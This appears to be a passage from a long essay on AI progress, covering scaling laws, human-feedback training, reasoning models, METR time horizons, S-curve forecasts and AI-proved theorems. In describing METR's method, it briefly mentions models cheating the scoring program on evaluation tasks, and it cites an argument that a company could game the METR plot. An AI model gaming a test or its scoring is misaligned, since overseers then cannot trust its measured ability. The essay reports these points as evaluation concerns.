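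In a 2025 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei recalled that the group first measured these trends on models that cost $1,000 to $10,000 to train. Many people at OpenAI doubted that the trends would continue. He also remembered predicting that the models would bring in billions of dollars within five years.

Records from the time support part of this account. OpenAI wrote in its announcement of GPT-2 that performance should rise with more computing and data, and Kaplan and colleagues expected larger models to keep getting better. But they wrote that researchers still had to find out whether a lower loss meant better results on practical tasks, and that smooth improvement in the loss could hide sudden changes in what a model could do.

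Brown and colleagues quote researchers who noted in 2020 that doubling a model's size had improved the LAMBADA record by only 1.5 points, and who argued that making everything bigger "is not the path forward". A small gain from one doubling was roughly what the scaling law predicted. Sceptics and supporters of scaling were looking at similar numbers, and disagreed mainly about whether many more doublings were affordable and would add up to something useful.

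Most users had good reason to be unimpressed by GPT-2 and GPT-3. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions, GPT-2 answered about 4% correctly. GPT-3 reached 15% without examples in its prompt and 30% with them. This was a large improvement, but someone who wanted a fact would still have got a wrong answer more than two-thirds of the time, and could have used a search engine instead.

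Errors also accumulate in longer tasks. If a job has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the whole job about 1% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82%. Researchers who track single steps see steady progress, while a customer who needs the finished job sees almost none until per-step accuracy is already high.

Danny Hernandez, who had measured the growth of computing while at OpenAI, gave a similar explanation in Clearer Thinking's *How quickly is AI advancing?* (August 2023). He said that progress had been "boring, boring, boring" and then suddenly interesting. He compared it to speech recognition, which people found frustrating until its accuracy reached about 95%, and placed the threshold for language models around ChatGPT and GPT-4. He, too, was speaking in hindsight, but *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations,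 and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a record of a workshop on GPT-3, reports that several participants thought the gains would continue in much larger models.

### How researchers revised the law

The 2020 law led laboratories to build models that were too large for the amount of text they trained on. Kaplan and colleagues had advised that a laboratory with ten times more computing should spend most of it on a bigger model. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to check this. They found that size and training text should grow in equal proportion:

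| With ten times more computing | Increase in model size | Increase in training text |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 5.5 times | 1.8 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | about 3.2 times | about 3.2 times |

To test the new rule, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training used as much computing as that of DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, but Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. It was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3. Because it was smaller than Gopher, Chinchilla was also much cheaper to run, which matters once a company has millions of users.

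Part of the earlier mistake came from the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Training works best if the learning rate falls on a schedule that matches the length of the run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for runs of different lengths, which made small amounts of training text look less effective than they were. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) adds that the two teams counted parameters differently. Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that store the vocabulary, which makes a large difference in small models.

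Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the formula, to

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because even a perfect reader cannot always guess the next word. With the 2020 formula, the loss would fall towards zero as models grew, although Kaplan and colleagues knew that it had to level off.

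Later work treats all such formulas as approximations. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that their form and constants may depend on the type of network and the range of sizes tested, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a scaling law a "local empirical model". There is also some progress in explaining the formulas. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts how fast the loss falls as the amount of training text grows. It bases the prediction on two measurable properties of language: how quickly longer context makes the next token easier to guess, and how quickly the connection between two tokens weakens as they get farther apart.

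None of these revisions overturned the main finding that more computing brings predictable gains. Hernandez estimated that training Chinchilla's way achieved the same results with a quarter to a third as much computing. Laboratories had made rapid progress for two years even while wasting much of their money.

### From text predictor to product

GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, which was often not what users wanted. If someone typed "Write a letter to my landlord about the heating", it was likely to continue with a list of other letters to write. Users learned to phrase requests as the beginning of a document that would naturally contain the answer.

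OpenAI fixed this with further training, in three steps:

1. People wrote good answers to sample requests, and the model trained on them.
2. The model gave several answers to each request and people ranked them. A second network, the reward model, learned to give higher scores to the answers they preferred.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the language model so that its answers would get higher scores.

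If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores rA and rB, the predicted chance that a person will prefer A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores mean an even chance of being chosen, and a lead of two points means a chance of about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the human choices as well as possible. The reward model then provides a score that a program can obtain millions of times without asking anyone, which most office work had lacked.

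Game research finally had a large practical use here. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, had tested learning from human preferences on Atari games and simulated robots. For the third step, OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation, the reinforcement learning algorithm it had used to train OpenAI Five.

The extra training made the models seem much more useful. OpenAI reported in early 2022 that its raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. According to the scaling law, the smaller model should have been much worse at predicting text, so loss was a poor guide to which models people would want to use.

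ChatGPT added a chat window and was free. Users no longer needed a developer account or skill in phrasing requests, and they could point out a wrong answer and get another. Altman announced that it had a million users after five days. The effects of the training, the interface and the price are hard to separate, because most people encountered all three at once. But OpenAI had offered models trained on instructions and ratings through its paid service since January 2022, and they did not attract a mass public. Easy, free access probably made much of the difference in November 2022.

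Anthropic could have released a chatbot before OpenAI did. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had an early version of its chatbot Claude shortly before ChatGPT came out, but delayed releasing it for about six months because of safety concerns. If so, at least two companies had a usable chatbot before one was publicly available.

### Research, scaling and the return of reinforcement learning

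In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, a co-creator of AlexNet and OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024, called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years. He expected another age of research to follow.

The age of scaling can reasonably be dated from 2020, when the scaling law and GPT-3 appeared. But OpenAI Five had already combined existing methods with far more computing power, and GPT-2 was an enlarged GPT-1. Research also remained necessary after 2020. The Chinchilla paper corrected the balance between model size and training data, and training on human ratings turned large models into products.

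Reinforcement learning became central again in reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. These models write out their working at length before they answer. In training, a model attempts many mathematics or programming problems, and a program checks the final answer or runs the code. The model then becomes more likely to produce the kinds of working that led to correct results. Like a game, a maths problem with a known answer gives a clear score without a human rater.

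This would not have worked with an untrained network, for the same reason that the Atari agents failed at Montezuma's Revenge. A network that picked at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would have a chance of about one in 10^94 of writing a particular 20-token answer, so it would never earn a reward. A model that has learned from billions of pages may solve a hard problem in about twenty of a thousand attempts, and training can then reinforce those successes.

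Sutskever said in the interview that companies might already be using more computing power for reinforcement learning than for predicting text, though he was relying on online posts. OpenAI's o3, which did most of the diagnosing in Microsoft's 2025 study of difficult medical cases, is a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning.

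## Whether AI progress was exponential

Whether AI has progressed exponentially depends on what one measures:

| Quantity | Growth | Shape on an ordinary chart |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used to train the largest models | four to five times a year, 2010–2024 | exponential |
| Loss of OpenAI's models on unseen code | down 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then 0.156 a year | nearly level, then a steep fall |
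| Score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems | under 2% in late 2024, 94% in September 2026 | S-curve, because scores stop at 100% |
| Time horizon on software tasks | doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, faster since | exponential or steeper |
| Anthropic's revenue | about tenfold a year in mid-2025 | exponential |

The figure for computing is an estimate by the research group Epoch AI. Computing and revenue show what companies spend and earn, not how able their systems are. The 2020 scaling law implies that spending can grow exponentially while performance improves slowly. Benchmarks measure ability, but only within a narrow range. The time horizon is the best-known attempt at a scale with no ceiling. It is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person takes.

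### METR's time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, introduced the measure in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Researchers assemble tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, or an expert's estimate where it has no reliable times.
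3. The AI model attempts each task six times with tools for running code. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring program.
4. A statistical fit gives the model's chance of success, p, on a task that takes people a time t.
5. The time horizon is the t at which p equals 50%.
6. A straight line through the logarithms of the horizons, plotted against the models' release dates, gives the doubling time.

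The fit in step 4 is

log(p/(1 − p)) = a − b · log2 t

where a and b are constants for each model. The left side is zero when p is 50%, so the horizon is 2^(a/b). Suppose that a model has a horizon of one hour and that its odds of success halve whenever the task gets twice as long. On a two-hour task the odds are 1 to 2, or 33%. On a fifteen-minute task they are 4 to 1, or 80%, so this model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. Real models fall off a little more gradually. GPT-5's horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.

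The next table gives 50% horizons for some leading models, and how high each would stand on a chart 20 centimetres tall with GPT-6 Astra at the top:

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Height on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | 0.003 mm |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | 0.01 mm |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 0.3 mm |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 8 mm |
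| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 11 mm |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours | 25 mm |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 60 mm |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a work week (40 hours) | 200 mm |

On a linear chart that includes later models, the rise in time horizon from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would be smaller than the thickness of the plotted line, even though the horizon grew 120-fold in those four years, doubling about every seven months. By this measure, the early models were on the flat part of an exponential.

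The doubling time has since shortened, and if it keeps shrinking, growth is faster than exponential. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In November 2026, METR updated its chart with much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information and gives the newest doubling time as about 3.6 months. The figure for GPT-6 Astra's horizon also comes from Faisal.

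### How far to trust the horizons

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. A model with this horizon may not be able to do everything an employee does in two hours. METR's tasks are self-contained, and the people who set the times were new to them, so the fair comparison is with a contractor on the first day. The 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. Among those that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

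The early values are the hardest to check. When METR (2026) revised its task suite in January, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models. GPT-2 and GPT-3 were not among them because including them would have required substantial changes to the software that lets models use tools.

METR was running out of tasks long enough to test the newest models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. *How to game the METR plot* objects that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results for tasks of two to four hours came from only six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, so a company could raise its model's time horizon by training it on such contests.

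These problems affect the horizons more than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but no variation he tried changed the doubling time by more than 10%. He could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, the measured times for those tasks would be too short, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

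The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem with METR's scale, which assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), they fitted a more flexible curve and found that difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth between GPT-4 and the models of 2024 thus required little improvement in ability. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

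Nearly all of METR's tasks have answers that a program can check. Its November update added some that need judgment, and the models did worse on those. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful.

### The sigmoid argument

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fit an S-curve that is about to level off. They fitted the curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. Its turning point, where growth begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025.

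An S-curve stops accelerating at half its ceiling. The best horizon was about 1.5 hours in April 2025 and 2.25 hours in August, so the fitted curve implies a ceiling of just under 4 hours.

The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimise this error, while METR minimised the error in the logarithm of the horizon. Without the logarithm, missing GPT-5 by ten minutes matters more than overestimating GPT-2 a hundredfold, because a hundred times two seconds is only about three minutes. The models before 2024 therefore had almost no influence on the S-curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

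They also proposed a reason for growth to slow. In their second model, the horizon depends on the product of the base language model's ability and the ability added by training it to reason, each of which follows its own S-curve. They prove that a product of staggered S-curves grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as one component after another saturates, and finally levels off. Their fit put the turning point for base models in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's until July 2026 and then flattened. Under this model, exponential growth continues only if researchers keep finding new components, and the data cannot show whether they will.

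Later models did much better than the simple S-curve predicted. Claude Opus 4.5, released days after the last model in the data, was already above the curve's implied ceiling, and Opus 4.6 was above it even at the bottom of its confidence interval. METR's seven-month doubling time was also too slow. Starting from GPT-5, it predicts a time horizon of only about four hours for February 2026. The two-component model has also predicted poorly. It showed growth tailing off by the autumn, but by then the reported horizon was a work week and still doubling.

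Scott Alexander's reply in Astral Codex Ten puts the Wharton forecast at the top of a list of premature S-curves. It beat years of official forecasts that solar power was about to level off, and United Nations projections that falling birth rates would soon stop falling. He accepts that every exponential ends, but thinks that someone who predicts when it will end needs a model of what is driving it. Without one, he would fall back on Lindy's Law, the rule that a process will on average last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a trend has run for T years, one version of the rule gives

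P(it lasts at least s more years) = T / (T + s)

Alexander dates the current trend from 2019, so its age in years, T, is about 7. The chance that the trend ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%, and it has an even chance of lasting seven more years.

Lindy's Law is a reasonable starting point, but it is weak evidence about any particular technology. Error rates on Switchboard, a test of telephone speech recognition, fell through most of the 1990s. A forecaster who applied the law in 2000 would have expected progress to continue for most of another decade, but error rates plateaued. Alexander's argument about S-curve fits is stronger. METR avoids these fits for the same reason he gives, that tiny differences in the data produce very different ceilings before a slowdown is visible.

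### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

A different challenge came from data on how AI performs in ordinary work. OpenAI and Google have both published figures on the tasks their own staff give to models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these figures with horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

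Part of the gap arises because Naam compares the best model anywhere with the models those companies were using. When he compares like with like, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. The 26.7-hour figure is also extrapolated from other benchmarks rather than measured by METR.

The rest of the gap is too large to dismiss, but much of it may come from differences in the tasks. METR removes badly specified tasks, while a company's staff ask for things that are vague, need information the model lacks or cannot be done at all. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections he has received. Such tasks would shorten the 80% horizon of the model above, whose odds of success halve each time task length doubles. If 15% of its real tasks are impossible at any length, it must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. That requires odds of 16 to 1, so its 80% horizon falls from a quarter of its 50%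 horizon on feasible tasks to a sixteenth. If 20% are impossible, it would have to succeed on all the others, so it has no 80% horizon.

Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations did. If that continues, the horizon for ordinary research work is growing more slowly than the horizon for METR's tasks, rather than just lagging behind it. Four months is too short a period to show whether it will continue.

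Tests at Epoch AI also suggest that benchmark scores are a poor guide to performance on ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own research, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two have nearly the same ECI scores.

### The 2026 loss data

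In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. It measured the loss after pretraining, the stage in which models learn to predict text, and before any reinforcement learning. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity fell by 2% a year in the first period and by 14% a year in the second.

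AI progress was not slow during the level stretch. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining loss barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over roughly the same years, METR's time horizon went from minutes to hours. Most of OpenAI's progress must have come from later stages of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively.

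The sudden fall may show OpenAI catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the company had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the line will not stay that steep. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that the sample of code was small.

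METR has also tried to explain why the loss broke from its trend when broader indexes of ability did not break from theirs. Its hypothesis, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which pretraining loss does not capture. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, released his company's loss curve in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning.

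Other measures suggest an earlier speed-up. Epoch AI compared how well several curve shapes fit four metrics and found that three of the metrics accelerated at around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. The fourth, which gave models five attempts at unusual programming problems without outside tools, rose in a straight line. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up later. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI assistance probably drove much of that gain, but had no decisive evidence.

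The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Progress at OpenAI and Anthropic roughly doubled in speed once, when each company began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and Anthropic's acceleration came about a year after OpenAI's. The recent record would then be two straight stretches with a bend between them. It is hard to say whether either stretch is exponential, because the size of a point on an index like the ECI is arbitrary, as it is on an IQ test.

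### How a score can hide progress

A model that gets each step of a job right with probability q completes 50 steps without a mistake with probability q^50. The number of steps it can complete with even odds is

n = ln 0.5 / ln q ≈ 0.69 / (1 − q)

| Accuracy per step | Chance of finishing 50 steps | Steps completed with even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 95% | 8% | 14 |
| 99% | 60% | 69 |
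| 99.9% | 95% | 693 |

As a model's accuracy on each step approaches 100%, small gains in accuracy greatly increase its chance of finishing a long task. The number of steps it can complete has no upper limit and grows tenfold whenever the error rate falls to a tenth, so if the error rate halves every seven months, the length of task the model can manage doubles every seven months. Ge and colleagues mention earlier research that found this effect in language models, where shrinking gains in single-step accuracy produced exponential growth in task length.

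A model can do better on real jobs than the formula implies, because it can find and fix its own mistakes. A programming agent that corrects nine out of ten of its errors has the same effective error rate as a model that makes a tenth as many errors and corrects none. This may be one reason horizons rose so quickly once models learned to check their own work.

#### Sudden abilities

The same arithmetic underlies a dispute about whether language models acquire abilities suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected many tasks on which small models did no better than chance and models above a certain size did far better. They called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models.

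Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* In one large collection of benchmarks, they found that more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two ways of scoring, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. If a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right half the time, it gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. At 90% accuracy per digit, that rises to 59%. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, GPT-3's sudden gains in arithmetic became gradual.

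Their result explains many of the jumps, but not all. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found some tasks on which models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a particular level, even with scoring that gave partial credit. The jumps are also real for users, since a person who needs a correct sum can't use an answer with only four of its five digits right. Researchers can use a smoother score to see a jump coming, if they find one in time.

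### Computer mathematics

In 1956 the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, began proving theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise that derives mathematics from logic. It worked backwards from the theorem towards the axioms, using rules of thumb to decide what to try. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter, and one of its proofs was neater than the book's. Simon and Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years.

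Search methods improved, but the combinatorial explosion limited them to small problems. By 1959 the logician Hao Wang had a program that proved more than 200 theorems from Principia Mathematica in under three minutes of computing. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map. They worked out how to generate nearly 2,000 cases, which a computer then checked. Simon and Newell's forecast that a computer would prove an important new theorem arguably came true only in 1996, almost thirty years late, when William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. The program, written at Argonne National Laboratory, searched for eight days. Few mathematicians changed how they worked as a result.

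In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a benchmark of problems from school math competitions, on which the best language model scored about 7%. They calculated that if the trend at the time continued, a model would need some 10^35 parameters to reach 40%. The next year Google's Minerva, with 540 billion parameters and further training on scientific text, scored 50%. By late 2024 OpenAI's o1 was scoring about 95%, and the best models' scores were too close together to rank them.

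Epoch AI launched FrontierMath that November, with several hundred unpublished problems that can take a specialist hours or days. Models solved fewer than 2% of them. OpenAI reported about 25% for o3 a month later, and Benjamin Todd, who reviewed AI forecasts in October 2026, put the best score at 94% by September. The benchmark was informative for less than two years. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 would all have scored near zero on it, although they differed enormously.

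Then models began proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. They also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. In November Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the 1970s. AI also helped resolve the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, that month.

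A graph of the number of famous theorems proved by AI would be almost flat for seventy years and then nearly vertical. The accuracy of each step in a model's reasoning explains much of this shape. One false step can ruin a proof, so a model that writes mostly correct mathematics proves almost nothing new. Programs such as Lean, which check every line of a formal proof, also let models find their mistakes without waiting for a mathematician.

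Step accuracy does not place the Logic Theorist and OpenAI's models on the same exponential curve. The early programs searched using rules written by people, and most of their improvement came from better search methods and faster computers. Nobody has a measure of mathematical ability that covers both these programs and language models, and METR's record of time horizons begins with GPT-2 in 2019. The evidence for exponential growth in ability therefore covers less than eight of the seventy years since the Logic Theorist.

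## What ended the slow periods, and why use lagged behind results

How fast AI systems improve does not determine when people start using them. In the six cases, wide use came between about one year and about 45 years after the first striking result. Translation and speech recognition have separate rows because they became useful at different times.

| Case | First striking result | First wide use | Years | What was missing | What ended the wait | Did the original method survive? |
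|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Georgetown–IBM demonstration, 1954 | Free translation on the web, 1997 | 43 | Readers who would accept rough output | The web | Hand-written rules lasted into the 2000s |
| Speech recognition | Audrey, 1952 | Dictation software, late 1990s | about 45 | Statistical methods, recordings, cheap computing | Faster desktop computers | No |
| Expert systems | XCON, 1979 | DEC's factories, 1980 | 1 | Very little | A few hundred more rules | At DEC, but most companies gave up on it |
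| Neural networks for images | Perceptron simulation, 1958 | Check reading, 1996 | 38 | A way to train hidden units | Backpropagation and faster computers | Yes, in a much extended form |
| Medical diagnosis | MYCIN's blinded test, 1979 | Software in radiology, about 2024 | about 45 | Links to hospital records, programs that learn from images | Neural networks | No |
| Self-driving cars | Dickmanns's van, 1987 | Driverless taxis, about 2024 | about 37 | Reliability | Years of testing and better software | Mostly not |
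| Language models | GPT-2, 2019 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 3 | Training on human ratings, easy access | A free chatbot | Yes |

Game-playing agents have no row because hardly anyone used them outside research, although their training methods later went into ChatGPT.

Some of these dates are debatable. For translation, the table uses the 1997 opening of AltaVista's Babel Fish, a free website that still relied on hand-written rules. Its output was rough but took only seconds. ALPAC had compared machine translation with the work of professional translators, but most visitors to Babel Fish would otherwise have had no translation at all.

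The starting dates matter more, because most of the long waits begin with a method that never became widely useful. IBM's statistical dictation system worked in 1984, about 13 years before dictation software sold widely. Yann LeCun began work on handwritten digits at Bell Laboratories eight years before banks used his check reader. IBM's first results in statistical translation came about 18 years before Google Translate opened in 2006. Much of a forty-year wait was therefore spent looking for a different method. A chart of the first method's progress would not have shown when that search would end. The table also leaves out research that never led to anything, so its average wait would be a poor forecast for a new line of work.

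### Computing power

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, thought AI had mainly been short of computing power. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he estimated that computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the typical AI program kept running at about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second).

A lack of money slowed the growth of computing power available to AI programs. In the 1950s the few AI centres had some of the largest computers of the day. Later there were more researchers and less money for each, so laboratories used falling prices to buy cheaper machines instead of faster ones. A 1-MIPS computer cost about $100,000 in the early 1980s, $10,000 by mid-decade and $1,000 in 1990. After that, the power available to an AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998.

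If Moravec was right, the resource that mattered most to AI was not growing during those thirty years, so they were not the early part of an exponential. His evidence was that abilities appeared as computers reached particular speeds. Computers could track a white line in live video at 1 MIPS, read most printed text at 10 MIPS, and follow a road at about 100 MIPS.

Computer chess gives his argument its strongest support. Computer companies lent chess programmers their biggest machines for the publicity, and the programs improved steadily from 1956 until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Over that period, the number of move sequences a program could examine rose ten-million-fold. But chess has fixed rules, and searching more moves improves play, so its history does not show that a bigger computer would have let SHRDLU cope with a real room.

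The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) that if progress depended on the power of each researcher's computer, the field should fire most of its researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec worked through an example. Suppose a researcher and a basic computer each cost $100,000 a year, the price of computing halves every year, and 1,000 researchers will have enough computing power for human-level AI in year 20. Firing half of them brings the date forward to year 19, and firing all but ten brings it forward to year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error, so he accepted that computing power was not the only limit.

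Hanson also noted that many AI researchers had avoided chess, speech and vision because these fields needed faster computers. They worked instead on problems where programs seemed to lack knowledge, and progress on those might not follow computing power at all. Expert systems, where most of the work was writing rules, are a good example. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, thought that existing computers were fast enough even for human-level intelligence and that the field lacked theory, as Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*.

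#### A test with later data

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much computing went into training 123 milestone systems. For the 19 pre-2010 systems in the analysis, the amount doubled about every 21 months. Over thirty years, that rate gives about 17 doublings, or roughly a 120,000-fold increase. The computing used to train these systems therefore kept up with the general growth in computing, which Moravec said AI had missed.

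Both findings could be correct. Sevilla and colleagues counted only systems that learned from data, while many of the programs Moravec had in mind used hand-written rules. They also counted total operations instead of speed, and a program that trains for a month uses about 700 times as much computing as one that trains for an hour on the same machine. Their 19 systems, spread over 58 years, are too few to rule out a long pause. The freeze Moravec described may well have occurred in ordinary AI laboratories, but it is doubtful for neural networks.

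From about 2010, training compute doubled about every 5.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 40-million-fold in twelve years, while hardware whose performance doubles every eighteen months would improve only about 250-fold. Most of the difference must have come from bigger budgets, longer training runs and chips better suited to neural networks. Companies spent this money because the networks had started to work, so the growth in compute was partly a result of their success as well as a cause of it. Graphics chips alone did not end the slow period, since researchers had trained convolutional networks on them by 2006, six years before AlexNet.

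Moravec also used computing power to forecast human-level machines. He estimated that a program needs about 1,000 MIPS to match the retina and, because the brain is about 100,000 times larger, 100 million MIPS to match a person. Anders Sandberg, commenting alongside Hanson, based his estimate on the signals passing between groups of brain cells and got a figure a hundred times higher. If computing power doubled every year, the higher figure would delay the date by less than seven years. It is harder to determine what a machine needs besides computing power. Moravec's 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* put the shortfall in computing at a factor of a million and concluded that engineers could close it in ten years.

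### Data

A learning program also needs data. In 1992 Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Sphinx II, which recognised several thousand words from speakers it had not been trained on. According to Moravec, the group trained it on hundreds of hours of speech from thousands of volunteers recruited with pizza and ice cream.

Researchers often had no control over the supply of data. IBM got its parallel French and English text from the records of the Canadian parliament, and much of its office English from the records of a lawsuit. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that people had written for each other. The price of computing fell fairly regularly, so a company such as Dragon Systems could plan for the desktop computers of a few years later, but nobody in 1970 could have planned for the web in the same way.

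Data and computing power also limit each other. Training a model of a given size on twice as much text takes twice as much computing, so a large collection of text is of little use to someone with a slow machine. Moravec observed that at 1 MIPS the best programs were carefully written by hand, but by 100 MIPS programs had so many adjustable parts that learning set them better than programmers could. Hand-written rules may therefore have been a sensible choice for a problem in 1970 and a poor choice for the same problem by 1995.

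But more data was not always enough. It improved the older methods in the ImageNet contest only a little, and a lack of data doesn't explain the first slow period in neural network research, when researchers had no way to train hidden units.

### Reliability and the cost of mistakes

Some systems were impressive long before they were reliable enough to use. How reliable they had to be depended on the cost of a mistake. Suppose that a correct result is worth v, a wrong one costs c, and the system is right with probability p. Without anyone checking its work, it is worth using only if

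p · v > (1 − p) · c

which means that p must be greater than c/(v + c):

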